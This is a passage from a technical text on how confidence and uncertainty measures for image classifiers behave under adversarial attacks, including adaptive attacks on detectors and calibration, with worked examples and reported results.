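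Consistency measures look at how the output responds to mild changes in the image. Kalita and Singh make six altered copies: a rotation by 2 degrees, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, a slight blur, and JPEG compression at quality 75. Label stability is the share of copies that keep the original label. Confidence deviation is the average absolute change in softmax confidence. The consistency score combines them with equal weights:

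consistency = ½ · label stability + ½ · (1 − confidence deviation)

Suppose an image has a confidence of 0.98, three of its six copies keep the label, and the copies' confidences are 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. Label stability is 0.5, confidence deviation is 0.16, and the consistency score is 0.67. The deviation term misses a copy that switches from cat to dog at the same confidence. Embedding drift measures how far the features h move when the image is altered, without using labels or probabilities.

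### The comparison on 14 networks

Kalita and Singh compared these kinds of measures on the 14 standard CIFAR-10 networks whose softmax results appeared earlier. They ran each network three times, on 500 test images per run, for 42 runs in total. The attack was PGD with ten steps of ε/4, and it did not take any of the measures into account. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing clean images from attacked ones. A value above 0.5 means the measure tends to rate clean images as more trustworthy. The last two columns replace the attacked images with ordinary photographs from two datasets the networks were not trained on, CIFAR-100 (objects from other classes) and SVHN (house numbers).

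| Measure | PGD 2/255 | PGD 4/255 | PGD 8/255 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 | 0.853 | 0.890 |
| Energy | 0.366 | 0.106 | 0.022 | 0.853 | 0.889 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 | 0.801 | 0.889 |
| Consistency score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 | 0.844 | 0.841 |
| Consistency, noise copy only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 | 0.846 | 0.910 |
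| Label stability | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.709 | 0.725 | 0.684 |
| Embedding drift | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 | 0.811 | 0.768 |

Kalita and Singh predicted before running the experiment that consistency would beat softmax confidence and the logit margin under attack, and it did in all 42 runs at every budget. It was also better at detecting wrong predictions in a mixed set of clean and attacked images, where its AUROC at 2/255 was 0.87, compared with 0.32 for softmax confidence.

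No measure is best in every test. Embedding drift is the best at all three attack budgets but among the worst on house numbers. On clean CIFAR-10 images, where the task is to find the classifier's own mistakes, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.920, compared with 0.904 for the consistency score. Consistency also requires seven passes per image instead of one, and took about 8 to 15 times as long on a laptop graphics card, so someone who expects no attacks has little reason to use it.

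### Why energy fails along with softmax confidence

Energy does well on house numbers but badly under PGD, because of how it relates to the cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy is the log-sum-exp of the logits minus the true class's logit, so an attack can raise it by increasing the log-sum-exp. This lowers the energy, which counts as higher confidence.

To see when this happens, imagine that the attacker could change the logits directly. A small step of size η along the cross-entropy gradient then changes each logit by η times its gradient entry, which, as derived earlier, is p_k for a wrong class and p_y − 1 for the true class y. The derivative of the log-sum-exp with respect to z_k is p_k, so to first order

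change in log-sum-exp = η · ( Σ_k p_k² − p_y ).

While the predicted label is still right, p_y is the largest probability. Each p_k² is then at most p_k times p_y, and the probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of squares can't exceed p_y. The bracket is therefore between −0.25 and 0. Once the label has flipped and some wrong class has nearly all the probability, the sum of squares is close to 1 and p_y is close to 0, so the bracket is close to 1.

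For the cat image, the bracket is −0.12 before the attack, −0.02 at the tie and 0.83 afterwards. So the attack first raises the energy slightly and then lowers it much faster, as in the earlier table (−4.17, −3.95, −5.07). With two classes, the bracket equals (1 − 2p_y)(1 − p_y), which changes sign exactly where the label flips.

A real attacker changes pixels, and the network determines which combinations of logits those changes can produce. The calculation therefore explains the direction of the effect but can't predict its size. The measured AUROCs fit the calculation well, since those for energy and softmax confidence differ by at most 0.004 at all three budgets.

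*Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless describes adversarial examples as high-energy images, but it defines energy as the negative of the true class's logit. Cross-entropy is this true-label energy minus the energy defined above. In the cat example, the true-label energy rises from −4 to −2, while the energy defined above falls from −4.17 to −5.07. A defender can't compute the true-label energy, because it depends on the label the classifier is meant to predict.

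*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) claims more broadly that adversarial examples typically lie near or beyond the edge of the data distribution, in regions of low density and hence high energy. Kalita and Singh's result contradicts this for ordinary energy on standard networks. At 8/255, the attacked image had the lower energy in about 98% of pairs. The claim depends on energy indicating how common an image is, and ordinary classifier training doesn't enforce that. Adding the same constant to all ten of an image's logits changes its energy but not the cross-entropy, even if the constant differs from image to image.

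An attack also doesn't need to lower the energy to succeed. Zhu and colleagues attacked a standard CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 with a loss that only lowers the true class's logit. Accuracy fell from 94.39% to 0.11%, compared with 0.12% with cross-entropy. Since raising the other logits doesn't improve this loss, the attack would probably leave energy and softmax confidence less badly reversed. This is a guess, but it is easy to test, and the possibility is another reason to report the loss along with any AUROC.

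### Why distances and consistency hold up better

The cross-entropy loss contains no term for the distance between an image's features and the class averages, or for the image's response to blurring. An attack may change these quantities as a side effect, but nothing pushes them toward values that look trustworthy.

Overshooting by PGD probably explains the rise from 0.723 to 0.875 for Mahalanobis distance. In a simplified example with a single feature, clean cats average −5 and clean dogs +5, each with a standard deviation of 1. A small attack moves a cat image to 0, which is 5 standard deviations from either average. A larger one moves it to 4, where it looks like an ordinary dog. A still larger one moves it to 12, which is 7 standard deviations beyond the average dog. Softmax confidence keeps rising from 0 to 12, but the distance falls until the image reaches the dog average at 5, then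 rises again.

This account is conjecture, since Kalita and Singh didn't trace the features. If it is correct, the distance measure would not detect an attack that stops at the right point. Nearest-neighbour distances would probably behave similarly, except that some versions first scale every feature vector to the same length, which would discard any overshoot that only lengthens the vector.

The consistency score falls with ε, from 0.829 to 0.726. Kalita and Singh prove an inequality that helps explain this. For an altered copy to change the label, some rival class has to gain at least the whole logit margin on the winning class. If Δ is the list of changes in the logits, with length ‖Δ‖ (the square root of the sum of squares), no rival can gain more than √2 · ‖Δ‖. A flip therefore requires

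logit margin ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖.

If blurring moves the logits by a length of 4, it can flip the label only when the margin is at most 5.7. An attacked image that has just crossed the boundary, with a margin of 3, may flip back. One that PGD has pushed to a margin of 12 can't. The six alterations have a fixed strength while the attack's margin grows with ε, so fewer attacked images should be unstable at the larger budgets. (Kalita and Singh also use the inequality for a certificate against such flips.)

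The other rows of the table support this reading. At 2/255, adding the confidence-deviation term to label stability raises the AUROC from 0.761 to 0.829. At 8/255 it adds almost nothing (0.709 against 0.726). Confidence that is already close to 1 hardly changes when the margin drops from 20 to 12, so the deviation term loses its signal. Embedding drift has no such ceiling, and its AUROC stays at 0.888 or above. It falls a little between 4/255 and 8/255, perhaps because mild blurring and compression remove a smaller share of a larger perturbation.

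Used alone, the noise copy does almost as badly as softmax confidence, with an AUROC of 0.061 at 8/255. Blur and JPEG compression smooth out fine patterns of the kind PGD adds, but random noise of about 2.6 brightness steps leaves the pattern in place and adds another on top. The label then stays wrong, the confidence stays near 1, and the attacked image looks more stable than a clean one. Checking consistency therefore protects the score only when the alterations undo part of the attack.

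This also explains why consistency doesn't help on clean images. Kalita and Singh grouped clean images by logit margin and tested whether, within a group, wrong predictions moved further than right ones when the image was altered. The AUROC averaged 0.515 over 84 runs, which is practically chance. At a given margin, how far a prediction moves is almost useless for judging whether it is correct, unless something has inflated the margin.

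Noise can inflate confidence, as attacks can. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.38. The response to blurring alone detected errors on these images with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the logit margin. But when Kalita and Singh fitted a combined score on other families of corruption and tested it on noise, the gain from adding consistency to confidence was only 0.002, so a defender needs to know what kind of disturbance to expect.

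All of these results come from an attack that was not designed to evade the measure. An attacker can evade the consistency score by adding it to the attack's objective, though in Kalita and Singh's test doing so eliminated most of the successful misclassifications.

### Reversing the score

An AUROC of 0.023 means that the detector separates attacked images from clean ones well but ranks them in the wrong order. In this one experiment, a defender who instead flags images with unusually high confidence gets an AUROC of 0.977, which is better than embedding drift at the same budget.

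The reversed rule, which treats high confidence as a sign of attack, becomes less reliable as the attack budget shrinks. Its AUROC is 0.977 at 8/255, 0.895 at 4/255 and 0.630 at 2/255. The attacker chooses the budget and doesn't need 8/255 against standard networks, because 4/255 already fools them almost every time. At budgets so small that attacked images barely cross the decision boundary, their confidence is lower than that of clean images, so the rule rates the clean images as more likely to be attacks.

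The attacker also chooses when to stop, so a gradual attack can end when the classifier gives the wrong label with ordinary confidence. Evading the reversed rule this way takes one extra line of code and doesn't reduce the number of successful attacks.

Flagging images with high confidence can give the defender many false alarms, even when the reversed AUROC is high. Suppose 2.3% of clean images have higher confidence than every attacked image, and all the other clean images have lower confidence. The reversed AUROC is then 0.977. To catch every attack, the defender also has to flag that 2.3% of clean images. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, that makes 23 false alarms per attack.

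Softmax confidence also separates CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.890. Reversing the score would lower this to 0.110. A defender could flag both very high and very low confidence and trust only the values in between, but most correct predictions on clean images have high confidence, and an attacker can stop at a middle value too. So the reversed score detects PGD that runs to the end at a large budget, which makes it useful for sorting a research dataset but close to useless for judging how far to trust a prediction.

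### Logits far outside the normal range

A more careful version of the same idea uses the logits, which keep rising after softmax confidence has reached its maximum. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) made three adversarial versions of a photograph of an arctic fox. A ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet labelled the original correctly with a confidence of 0.99. It labelled all three adversarial versions "radio" with a confidence of 1, although their largest logits were about 100, 500 and 4,000.

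That network's highest logit on any image in the ImageNet validation set was about 52, and its highest for the class "radio" was about 23. Softmax confidence does not show the difference because computers round it to exactly 1 at much smaller margins.

Ozbulak and colleagues set no ε limit on these attacks and required only that pixel values stay between 0 and 255. They followed the gradient of the target class's logit directly. The figure of 4,000 is therefore a value the network can output for some valid image, and PGD at 8/255 may produce much lower values. Kalita and Singh's energy results suggest that PGD raises the logits at ordinary budgets, but by an unknown amount.

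The same paper describes an attack that raises two wrong classes together. Because the two logits remain close, average softmax confidence stayed at about 0.6, even as further optimisation made the images more likely to fool a second network. Someone judging these images by their confidence would have called the attack weak. Raising more classes together would lower the confidence further.

A year later, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, turned the observation into a detector. For each class, they take the correctly classified training images and find the first and third quartiles, Q1 and Q3, of the winning logit. The system flags an image if its largest logit exceeds

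threshold = Q3 + k · (Q3 − Q1).

If the middle half of dog photographs have dog logits between 8 and 12, the threshold with k = 3 is 24. Across five combinations of dataset and network, k = 3 flagged at most 0.07% of genuine images, and the k needed to flag none ranged from 2.2 to 4.9. The check takes almost no extra computation, since it only compares a number the network has already computed with a stored threshold.

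It is much less clear how many attacks the system detects. The paper reports coverage of 26% on MNIST, 68% on CIFAR-10 and 75% to 89% on ImageNet, and describes these figures as the approximate proportion of adversarial examples detected. But coverage is calculated as the share of the logit range that lies above the threshold, averaged over classes. If the threshold is 24 and the highest logit any attack reached is 240, coverage is 90%, yet the system would detect no attacks if they all ended with a logit of 15. Coverage also rises with image size mainly because the highest reachable logit rises, by a factor of 200 from MNIST to ImageNet.

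An attacker who stops early ends up in that position. To change the label, the wrong logit only has to exceed the true one, and the attack lowers the true one at the same time. If a cat image gets a cat logit of 10 and a dog logit of 15, it is labeled dog with a confidence of 0.993, ignoring other classes, even though the dog logit is well below 24. Ozbulak and colleagues concede that an attacker who knows the model can cap the logits, and they propose the threshold only as a first filter that takes little computation. That seems a fair use for it, since it catches careless attacks while rejecting almost no clean images.

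### Dropout and Gaussian processes under PGD

The evidence on dropout is mixed. Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked small convolutional networks and computed uncertainty from 50 dropout passes. They also computed a closeness score. They trained a second network to recover the original class from the last hidden layer's features on clean, noisy and attacked images, and the score is the probability this second network gives to the label the classifier chose. The table shows their AUROCs for detecting PGD. Fashion-MNIST contains small grey images of clothing.

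| Dataset | ε | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Entropy | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| MNIST | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

On MNIST, the dropout measures lose most of their value at the larger budget. Tuna and colleagues explain this with a single image attacked at rising budgets. Its uncertainty was highest near the point where the label changed, then fell as the network grew more confident in the wrong answer. Softmax confidence follows the same pattern, and averaging 50 dropout passes didn't prevent it. The passes share their weights, so a perturbation that fools the full network will probably fool most of its thinned versions too.

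The CIFAR-10 results seem to contradict this, because there the dropout measures improve with ε. The explanation may be that Tuna and colleagues built their detector by fitting a logistic regression to clean, noisy and attacked images, and such a model can learn that attacked images have *low* uncertainty. In that case, the AUROC of 0.94 would be a reversed score of the kind discussed above. Their CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of only 80.79%, so its uncertainty must have been noticeable on many clean images, and attacked images with abnormally low uncertainty would stand out. On MNIST, where accuracy was 99.10%, uncertainty is also very low on clean digits, so low uncertainty does little to distinguish attacked ones.

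This explanation is conjecture, and it doesn't fit one result well. Dividing epistemic by aleatoric uncertainty gave an AUROC of 0.44 on MNIST at ε = 0.30, whereas a fitted model should normally reach at least 0.5. Average uncertainties for clean and attacked images would show whether the explanation is correct.

The closeness score improves with ε on all three datasets, as Mahalanobis distance did for Kalita and Singh. But the closeness score had an advantage, since its second network had trained on images from the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start. Its results are weak at small ε because when an attack fails to change the label, the two networks' outputs agree and the score looks normal.

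Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures*, found a sharper contrast between dropout and distance. Their classifier has two classes, real photographs and AI-generated images, and 99.79% accuracy on clean images. They also trained a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty depends on how similar an input is to the training examples. With k(a, b) for the similarity of two inputs, k for the list of similarities between the new input and the training examples, and K for the table of similarities among the training examples themselves, the textbook formula without noise is

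variance = k(x, x) − kᵀ K⁻¹ k.

The variance is low close to training examples and high far from them, so this is a distance measure in effect. The researchers set a threshold for each measure and counted how many wrong predictions it rejected under ten-step PGD at three budgets:

- Gaussian process variance rejected 99.7% to 100% of the wrong predictions and accepted 70% to 78% of the right ones.
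- Dropout entropy rejected about 28% of the wrong predictions and accepted all the right ones.
- A weighted combination of all their measures rejected 73% to 75% of the wrong predictions and accepted 91% to 94% of the right ones.
- Total Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in the weights, rejected every prediction, right or wrong.

Another Fisher measure rejected almost nothing at the smallest budget, everything at the middle one and nothing at the largest, so its threshold was useless under attack.

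Yumlembam and colleagues applied the budgets of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 to rescaled pixel values, so the experiment tested only small perturbations, about 0.6/255 to 2.9/255 on the usual scale. Accuracy under PGD also rose with the budget, from 35.5% to 40.6%. Worst-case accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, so the attack was missing errors. At the largest budget, it made the classifier label all 8,000 generated images as real, but caused errors on only 1,508 of the 8,000 real photographs. A stronger attack would produce a different set of wrong predictions, and the rejection rates might change. However, the ranking of the Gaussian process above dropout agrees with the results for distance measures in the other two studies.

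### Ensembles and evidential models

There is less evidence on how ensembles perform under attack. Kalita and Singh tested a kind that takes little compute, with five final layers on the same frozen features, but only on clean images. Its softmax confidence detected errors with an AUROC of 0.854, compared with 0.851 for a single final layer. Networks that share nearly all their weights can't differ much in their predictions. The three-network ensemble that Grabinski and colleagues attacked, described earlier, was still comparatively confident in its wrong predictions.

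Disagreement between separately trained networks may be a more useful measure. Suppose two networks see the attacked cat image. They might both give dog 0.95 and cat 0.01, or the first might give dog 0.95 and the second fox 0.95, with both still giving cat 0.01. In the second case, the averaged confidence is below 0.5 and the mutual information is high. The attacker's cross-entropy on the averaged probabilities is −ln 0.01 = 4.6 in both cases, so the loss doesn't require the networks to agree. But adversarial examples often transfer between networks, and if they tend to transfer with the same wrong label, the networks will agree anyway. An attacker can also add a reward for agreement to the loss.

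Evidential models try to get a similar signal from one network in one pass. The network outputs an amount of evidence e_k ≥ 0 for each class. With K classes and total evidence Σ e_k,

probability of class k = (e_k + 1) / (K + Σ e_j), and uncertainty = K / (K + Σ e_j).

An image with no evidence for any class has an uncertainty of 1. Networks can compute evidence in several ways, one of which is exp(z_k). With that choice, the total evidence is the same sum that appears in the energy, and the uncertainty becomes K / (K + exp(−energy)). The uncertainty then ranks images exactly as energy does. For the cat logits, it is 0.044 before the attack, 0.055 at the tie and 0.019 afterwards.

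The attacker's loss here would be minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. Adding evidence for a wrong class raises this loss and also lowers the uncertainty. In theory, then, PGD pushes an evidential network trained only on clean images toward confident errors, just as it does an ordinary network. Training on adversarial examples could change how the network assigns evidence. A test of this argument would have to measure the uncertainty under attack, since networks trained with an evidential loss may have very different logits from the ones in this example.

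## Testing a confidence measure against an attacker who targets it

Distance and consistency measures worked fairly well against plain PGD, but that attack is designed only to raise the classifier's loss. A measure that flags the resulting images may still miss misclassified images produced in other ways.

In the earlier example, the true logit leads by 4a − 2b + 3c − 2, which is 1.0 for the three-pixel image (0.5, 0.4, 0.6). Suppose a detector flags any image whose values add up to less than 1.4. With ε = 0.2, plain PGD ends at (0.3, 0.6, 0.4), where the wrong logit leads by 0.8. The detector catches this attack because the values add up to 1.3. An attacker who knows the rule lowers c by 0.1 instead of 0.2 and submits (0.3, 0.6, 0.5). The wrong logit still leads by 0.5, and the image passes because its values add up to 1.4.

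The attacker could do this because plain PGD had gone further than necessary. It usually does against a standard model, so an attacker with a budget of 8/255 has plenty of room to make the image look normal. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) recounts how detectors that caught nearly every standard attack have failed once the attacker knew about them.

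### How to run the test

An evaluator should first write down what the attacker knows. In the white-box case, this knowledge includes the network's weights, the formula for the measure, any quantities fitted to training data (such as class averages) and the threshold. If the measure uses random noise, the attacker knows how the defender draws it but not the values drawn.

The next step is to add the measure to the attack's objective. Let s(x′) be the score, with higher values meaning "more trustworthy". The attacker then maximises

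L(x′, y) + λ · s(x′)

inside the usual ball. A weight of λ = 0 gives plain PGD. Because PGD uses only the sign of each slope, λ decides which of the two terms wins at each pixel value. If the loss has a slope of 0.3 at some pixel value and the score has a slope of −0.2, the combined slope is 0.1 at λ = 1 and −0.1 at λ = 2, so the pixel value moves the other way.

The right weight λ depends on the scale of the confidence measure. A Mahalanobis distance can run into the hundreds, while a consistency score stays between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, the distance might dominate the loss, while the consistency score might have almost no effect. The evaluator should therefore try values of λ across several orders of magnitude.

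Which image the program keeps also matters. Ledda and colleagues observed that saving the first misclassified image makes detection easier, because uncertainty peaks near the decision boundary. If the program finds an image that is misclassified and passes the detector, it should keep that image rather than one that is only misclassified.

Finally, the evaluator sets the threshold on clean images, for example so that it flags 5% of them, and measures how many attacked images both get a wrong label and pass the threshold. Users of the system need this joint rate. An attacker can choose a different λ for each image, so an image should count if the attack succeeds with any of the values tried. The checks for a weak attack also apply here, particularly because a two-part objective is harder to optimise than the loss alone.

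### The adaptive attack on the consistency score

Kalita and Singh ran an adaptive attack on their consistency score, using four of their 14 networks and 20 steps of ε/8. The attack maximises the cross-entropy of the image minus λ times an instability penalty. The penalty is the average, over the six altered copies, of the copy's cross-entropy plus the change in confidence. The copy's cross-entropy is measured against the label the network *currently* gives the attacked image.

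JPEG compression rounds numbers, so its gradient is useless to the attacker. Kalita and Singh used a standard workaround in which the attack compresses the image normally but computes gradients as if compression left the image unchanged. The attacker's random noise was also separate from the defender's.

| λ | ε | Labels changed | AUROC, clean against attacked | AUROC, right against wrong (softmax) | AUROC, right against wrong (consistency) |
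|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4/255 | 98% | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 8/255 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 4/255 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 8/255 | 86% | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 4/255 | 6% | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 8/255 | 9% | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.82 |

The last two columns compare right and wrong predictions among attacked images only.

At 4/255 with a weight of 5, the attack succeeded on only 6% of images, yet the detection AUROC was just 0.09. The AUROC covers every attacked image, including the 94% whose label didn't change, so it mostly reflects failed attacks. These attacks lowered the AUROC by leaving the images looking more stable than clean ones, but images that keep their label do no harm.

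The same mixing makes the result for λ = 1 at 4/255 hard to interpret. The overall AUROC is an average over the two groups:

0.67 = 0.70 × (AUROC for changed labels) + 0.30 × (AUROC for unchanged labels)

Kalita and Singh don't report separate results for the unchanged images and the successful attacks. If the unchanged images have an AUROC of 0.09, as nearly all the images did at λ = 5, the successful attacks have an AUROC of 0.92 and are easier to detect than plain PGD. If the unchanged images have an AUROC of 0.5, the successful attacks have an AUROC of 0.74 and are harder to detect than plain PGD.

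They don't report a joint rate either, and it can't be calculated from these columns. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the joint rate for 4/255 and λ = 1 could be anywhere from 0 to 70%. At λ = 5 it can't exceed 6%, because only 6% of the labels changed. This is why the middle weight matters most. If 15% of the successful attacks passed at λ = 0, 40% at λ = 1 and 90% at λ = 5, the joint rates would be about 15%, 28% and 5%, and an evaluator who ran only the two extremes would miss the worst case.

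In the table, the consistency score has an AUROC of 0.76 against plain PGD attacks at 8/255. A detector with that AUROC can catch at most 80% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate (0.76 / 0.95), so at least a fifth of these attacks get past the score, even though they don't target it.

Kalita and Singh conclude that under this objective an attacker can fool the network or stay stable, but rarely both. I would not put much weight on this trade-off, because the penalty opposes the attack until the label flips. Before then, the network's current label is the true one, so the penalty favors copies that the network confidently classifies correctly. At λ = 5, this pull toward the true class is about five times as strong as the push away from it, so it is unsurprising that most attacks never crossed the boundary.

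An attacker could avoid the conflict by picking one wrong class at the start and pushing both the image and its copies towards it. Kalita and Singh did not test such an objective. They say that stronger attacks may break the trade-off, and they claim no robustness. Their adaptive attack also targeted only the consistency score, not embedding drift or Mahalanobis distance, which had the highest AUROCs under plain PGD at 8/255.

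### Attacks that leave the label alone

An attacker who targets a confidence measure may not need to change any labels. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack on only the ranking of predictions by confidence. The attack computes the gradient of the confidence score and uses its sign to take one step that lowers the score if the prediction is right and raises it if the prediction is wrong. If the step changes the label, the attack halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times. Accuracy therefore does not change, so monitoring it would not reveal the attack.

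The attack harms a system that uses *selective prediction*, meaning that it acts on predictions above a confidence threshold and abstains on the rest. Its coverage is the share of images it accepts, and its selective risk is the error rate among those images.

Take ten images, eight classified correctly and two wrongly, and a threshold of 0.8.

| | Confidence of the right predictions | Confidence of the wrong predictions |
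|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 | 0.75, 0.55 |
| After | 0.90, 0.84, 0.78, 0.72, 0.66, 0.60, 0.55, 0.51 | 0.97, 0.88 |

Before the attack, the system accepts seven images and classifies them all correctly. Afterwards it accepts four and misclassifies two of them, so coverage falls from 70% to 40% and selective risk rises from 0 to 50%. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 restores coverage to 70%, but two of the seven accepted predictions are still wrong. Accuracy on all ten images stays at 80%, while the AUROC for right against wrong predictions drops from 0.94 to 0.06.

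Small perturbations are enough to attack a confidence measure because no image has to cross a decision boundary. A perturbation does some harm if it moves one wrong prediction above one right prediction in the confidence ranking.

### The results on ImageNet

Galil and El-Yaniv summarise the ranking by the average selective risk over all coverages (the area under the risk-coverage curve). A random ranking gives the network's ordinary error rate, e. The worst ranking puts every error first, which gives e + e · ln(1/e). The last column of the table is calculated from that formula, and the other columns are their white-box results for softmax confidence.

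| Network | Accuracy | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.01% | 7.0% | 26.9% | 55.5% | 58.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.67% | 6.9% | 29.2% | 55.3% | 55.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.85% | 9.0% | 37.7% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.15% | 6.7% | 26.1% | 52.2% | 56.6% |
| VGG-16 | 73.48% | 8.1% | 36.2% | 57.2% | 61.7% |

A budget of 0.0005, about an eighth of one brightness step, already makes all five rankings worse than random. At 0.005, or 1.3 steps, the rankings are close to the worst possible. If a user kept only the 20% of predictions in which EfficientNet-B0 was most confident, almost all of them would be wrong.

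Saving the image to an 8-bit file would erase the attack at the smaller budget. Even at a budget of 0.005, the average step on ResNet-50 after halving was only about 0.6/255, which rounding would change considerably. Tests of systems that read ordinary image files should measure the damage after saving and reloading the image.

The attacker also needs the true labels, or a second model accurate enough to guess them. Access to the target's weights is less important. When Galil and El-Yaniv computed the gradients on ten other ResNet-50 networks, an attack with a budget of 0.005 raised the average selective risk of the target ResNet-50 to 43.7%, and that of the other four architectures to between 18.5% and 23.7%.

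Ensembles and dropout gave limited protection. These are the white-box results, with the dropout attack aimed at the ordinary softmax score:

| System | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 7.0% | 26.9% | 55.5% |
| Ensemble of 3 | 6.5% | 17.7% | 53.3% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 6.4% | 15.5% | 52.3% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 6.3% | 13.4% | 51.1% |
| MobileNetV2, 30 dropout passes | 9.5% | 34.3% | 62.3% |
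| VGG-16, 30 dropout passes | 8.6% | 33.4% | 50.3% |

Using ten networks halved the damage at the smaller budget but made little difference at the larger one. With dropout, attacking the softmax score of a single pass usually did more harm than attacking the dropout entropy. The exceptions were the smallest budget and VGG-16 with ten passes, where attacking the entropy reached 52.1% and attacking the softmax score reached 40.8%. Because neither attack is always stronger, an evaluator should run both.

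The fourth target was SelectiveNet, a network with an additional output that learns when to abstain. Galil and El-Yaniv tested it on CIFAR-10 rather than ImageNet. One version, built on VGG-16, accepts 77.8% of the images, or 7,780 of the 10,000 in the test set. Its selective risk was 0.67%, or about 52 errors. Under the softmax attack at 0.005, the risk at the same coverage rose to 8.29%, or about 645 errors. The network makes 646 errors on the whole test set, so under attack it accepted nearly all of its wrong predictions.

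### Raising or lowering confidence everywhere

An attacker without the true labels can still push every score in the same direction. Ledda and colleagues distinguish two such attacks. An overconfidence attack lowers the uncertainty on every image, so a doctor accepts scans that needed a second look. An underconfidence attack raises the uncertainty, so the doctor has to review every scan and the system is useless.

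They ran only the overconfidence attack, using PGD with 150 steps on CIFAR-10 at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Their best version maximises the probability of the class the network already predicts, averaged over the dropout passes or ensemble members. It lowered uncertainty more than a direct attack on the variance did, without reducing accuracy.

If an attack raises the classifier's confidence on every image, right and wrong predictions may keep much of their ranking by confidence. An attacker who alters only some of the images is more dangerous. In a second experiment, the researchers mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 CIFAR-100 images, whose classes the networks were not trained on, and attacked only the CIFAR-100 images. As the attack budget grew, the systems began to reject the CIFAR-10 images first.

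Ledda and colleagues call ensembles the least robust method they tested, which seems to contradict Galil and El-Yaniv. They do so because attacks at 8/255 cut the variance of a five-network ensemble to around 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻⁴ for dropout. Both results can be true, because Ledda and colleagues measured how far the uncertainty fell, whereas Galil and El-Yaniv measured the ranking of right and wrong predictions and compared ensembles with a single network. The attack budgets also differ by a factor of at least six, and the ensembles' advantage in the ImageNet table was already shrinking at 0.005.

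Ledda and colleagues attacked a network that labels each image by the nearest class centre in feature space and uses the distance to that centre as its uncertainty. An ordinary attack on the label moves the image towards a wrong centre, which also lowers the uncertainty, so the attacker doesn't have to trade one goal against the other. A distance measure has a better chance of withstanding attack when a separate layer chooses the label, as with the Mahalanobis distance on an ordinary classifier.

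Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, aim at calibration instead of ranking. Their attacks accept a change to the image only if it improves the objective and keeps the label. Besides overconfidence and underconfidence attacks, they describe two combinations:

- The maximum miscalibration attack raises confidence on wrong predictions and lowers it on right ones, as Galil and El-Yaniv do.
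- The random confidence attack draws a target between 1/K and 1 for each image and moves the confidence towards it. The scores look plausible but no longer carry information, so where the attack reaches its targets the AUROC for right against wrong predictions should be near 0.5.

They also prove a ceiling for the first of these. With accuracy q and K classes, the wrong predictions can reach a confidence of 1 and the right ones can fall to 1/K, which gives

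ECE = (1 − q) · 1 + q · (1 − 1/K) = 1 − q/K.

With 95% accuracy and ten classes, ECE can be at most 0.905. The attack may stop well short of that, because for right predictions it minimizes only the gap between the two largest probabilities, which is zero at any tie, including one at 0.5 each. If every right prediction ended at 0.5, ECE would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, still a severe calibration error for a network whose accuracy hasn't changed.

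Obadinma and colleagues report that the attacks were highly effective on both convolutional networks and vision transformers, with both PGD and Square Attack.

### Testing labels and confidence separately

The evidence is mixed on whether a network whose labels withstand attack also has confidence scores that do. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked an EfficientNet-B0 trained partly on adversarial images and found no significant gain over the standard version. Its average selective risk was 14.5% at an attack budget of 0.0005, half that of the standard version, but 57.0% at 0.005, slightly worse than the standard version. However, the model was trained with AdvProp, which uses adversarial images mainly to improve accuracy on clean ones, so this result is weak evidence about models trained to withstand PGD.

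Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, tested 23 such models from RobustBench. For each image they ran an underconfidence and an overconfidence attack, and took the difference between the highest and lowest entropy reached. A small difference means that the attacker has little control over the score. They conclude that adversarial training does help, but the models with the best accuracy under attack were not always the ones with the steadiest scores:

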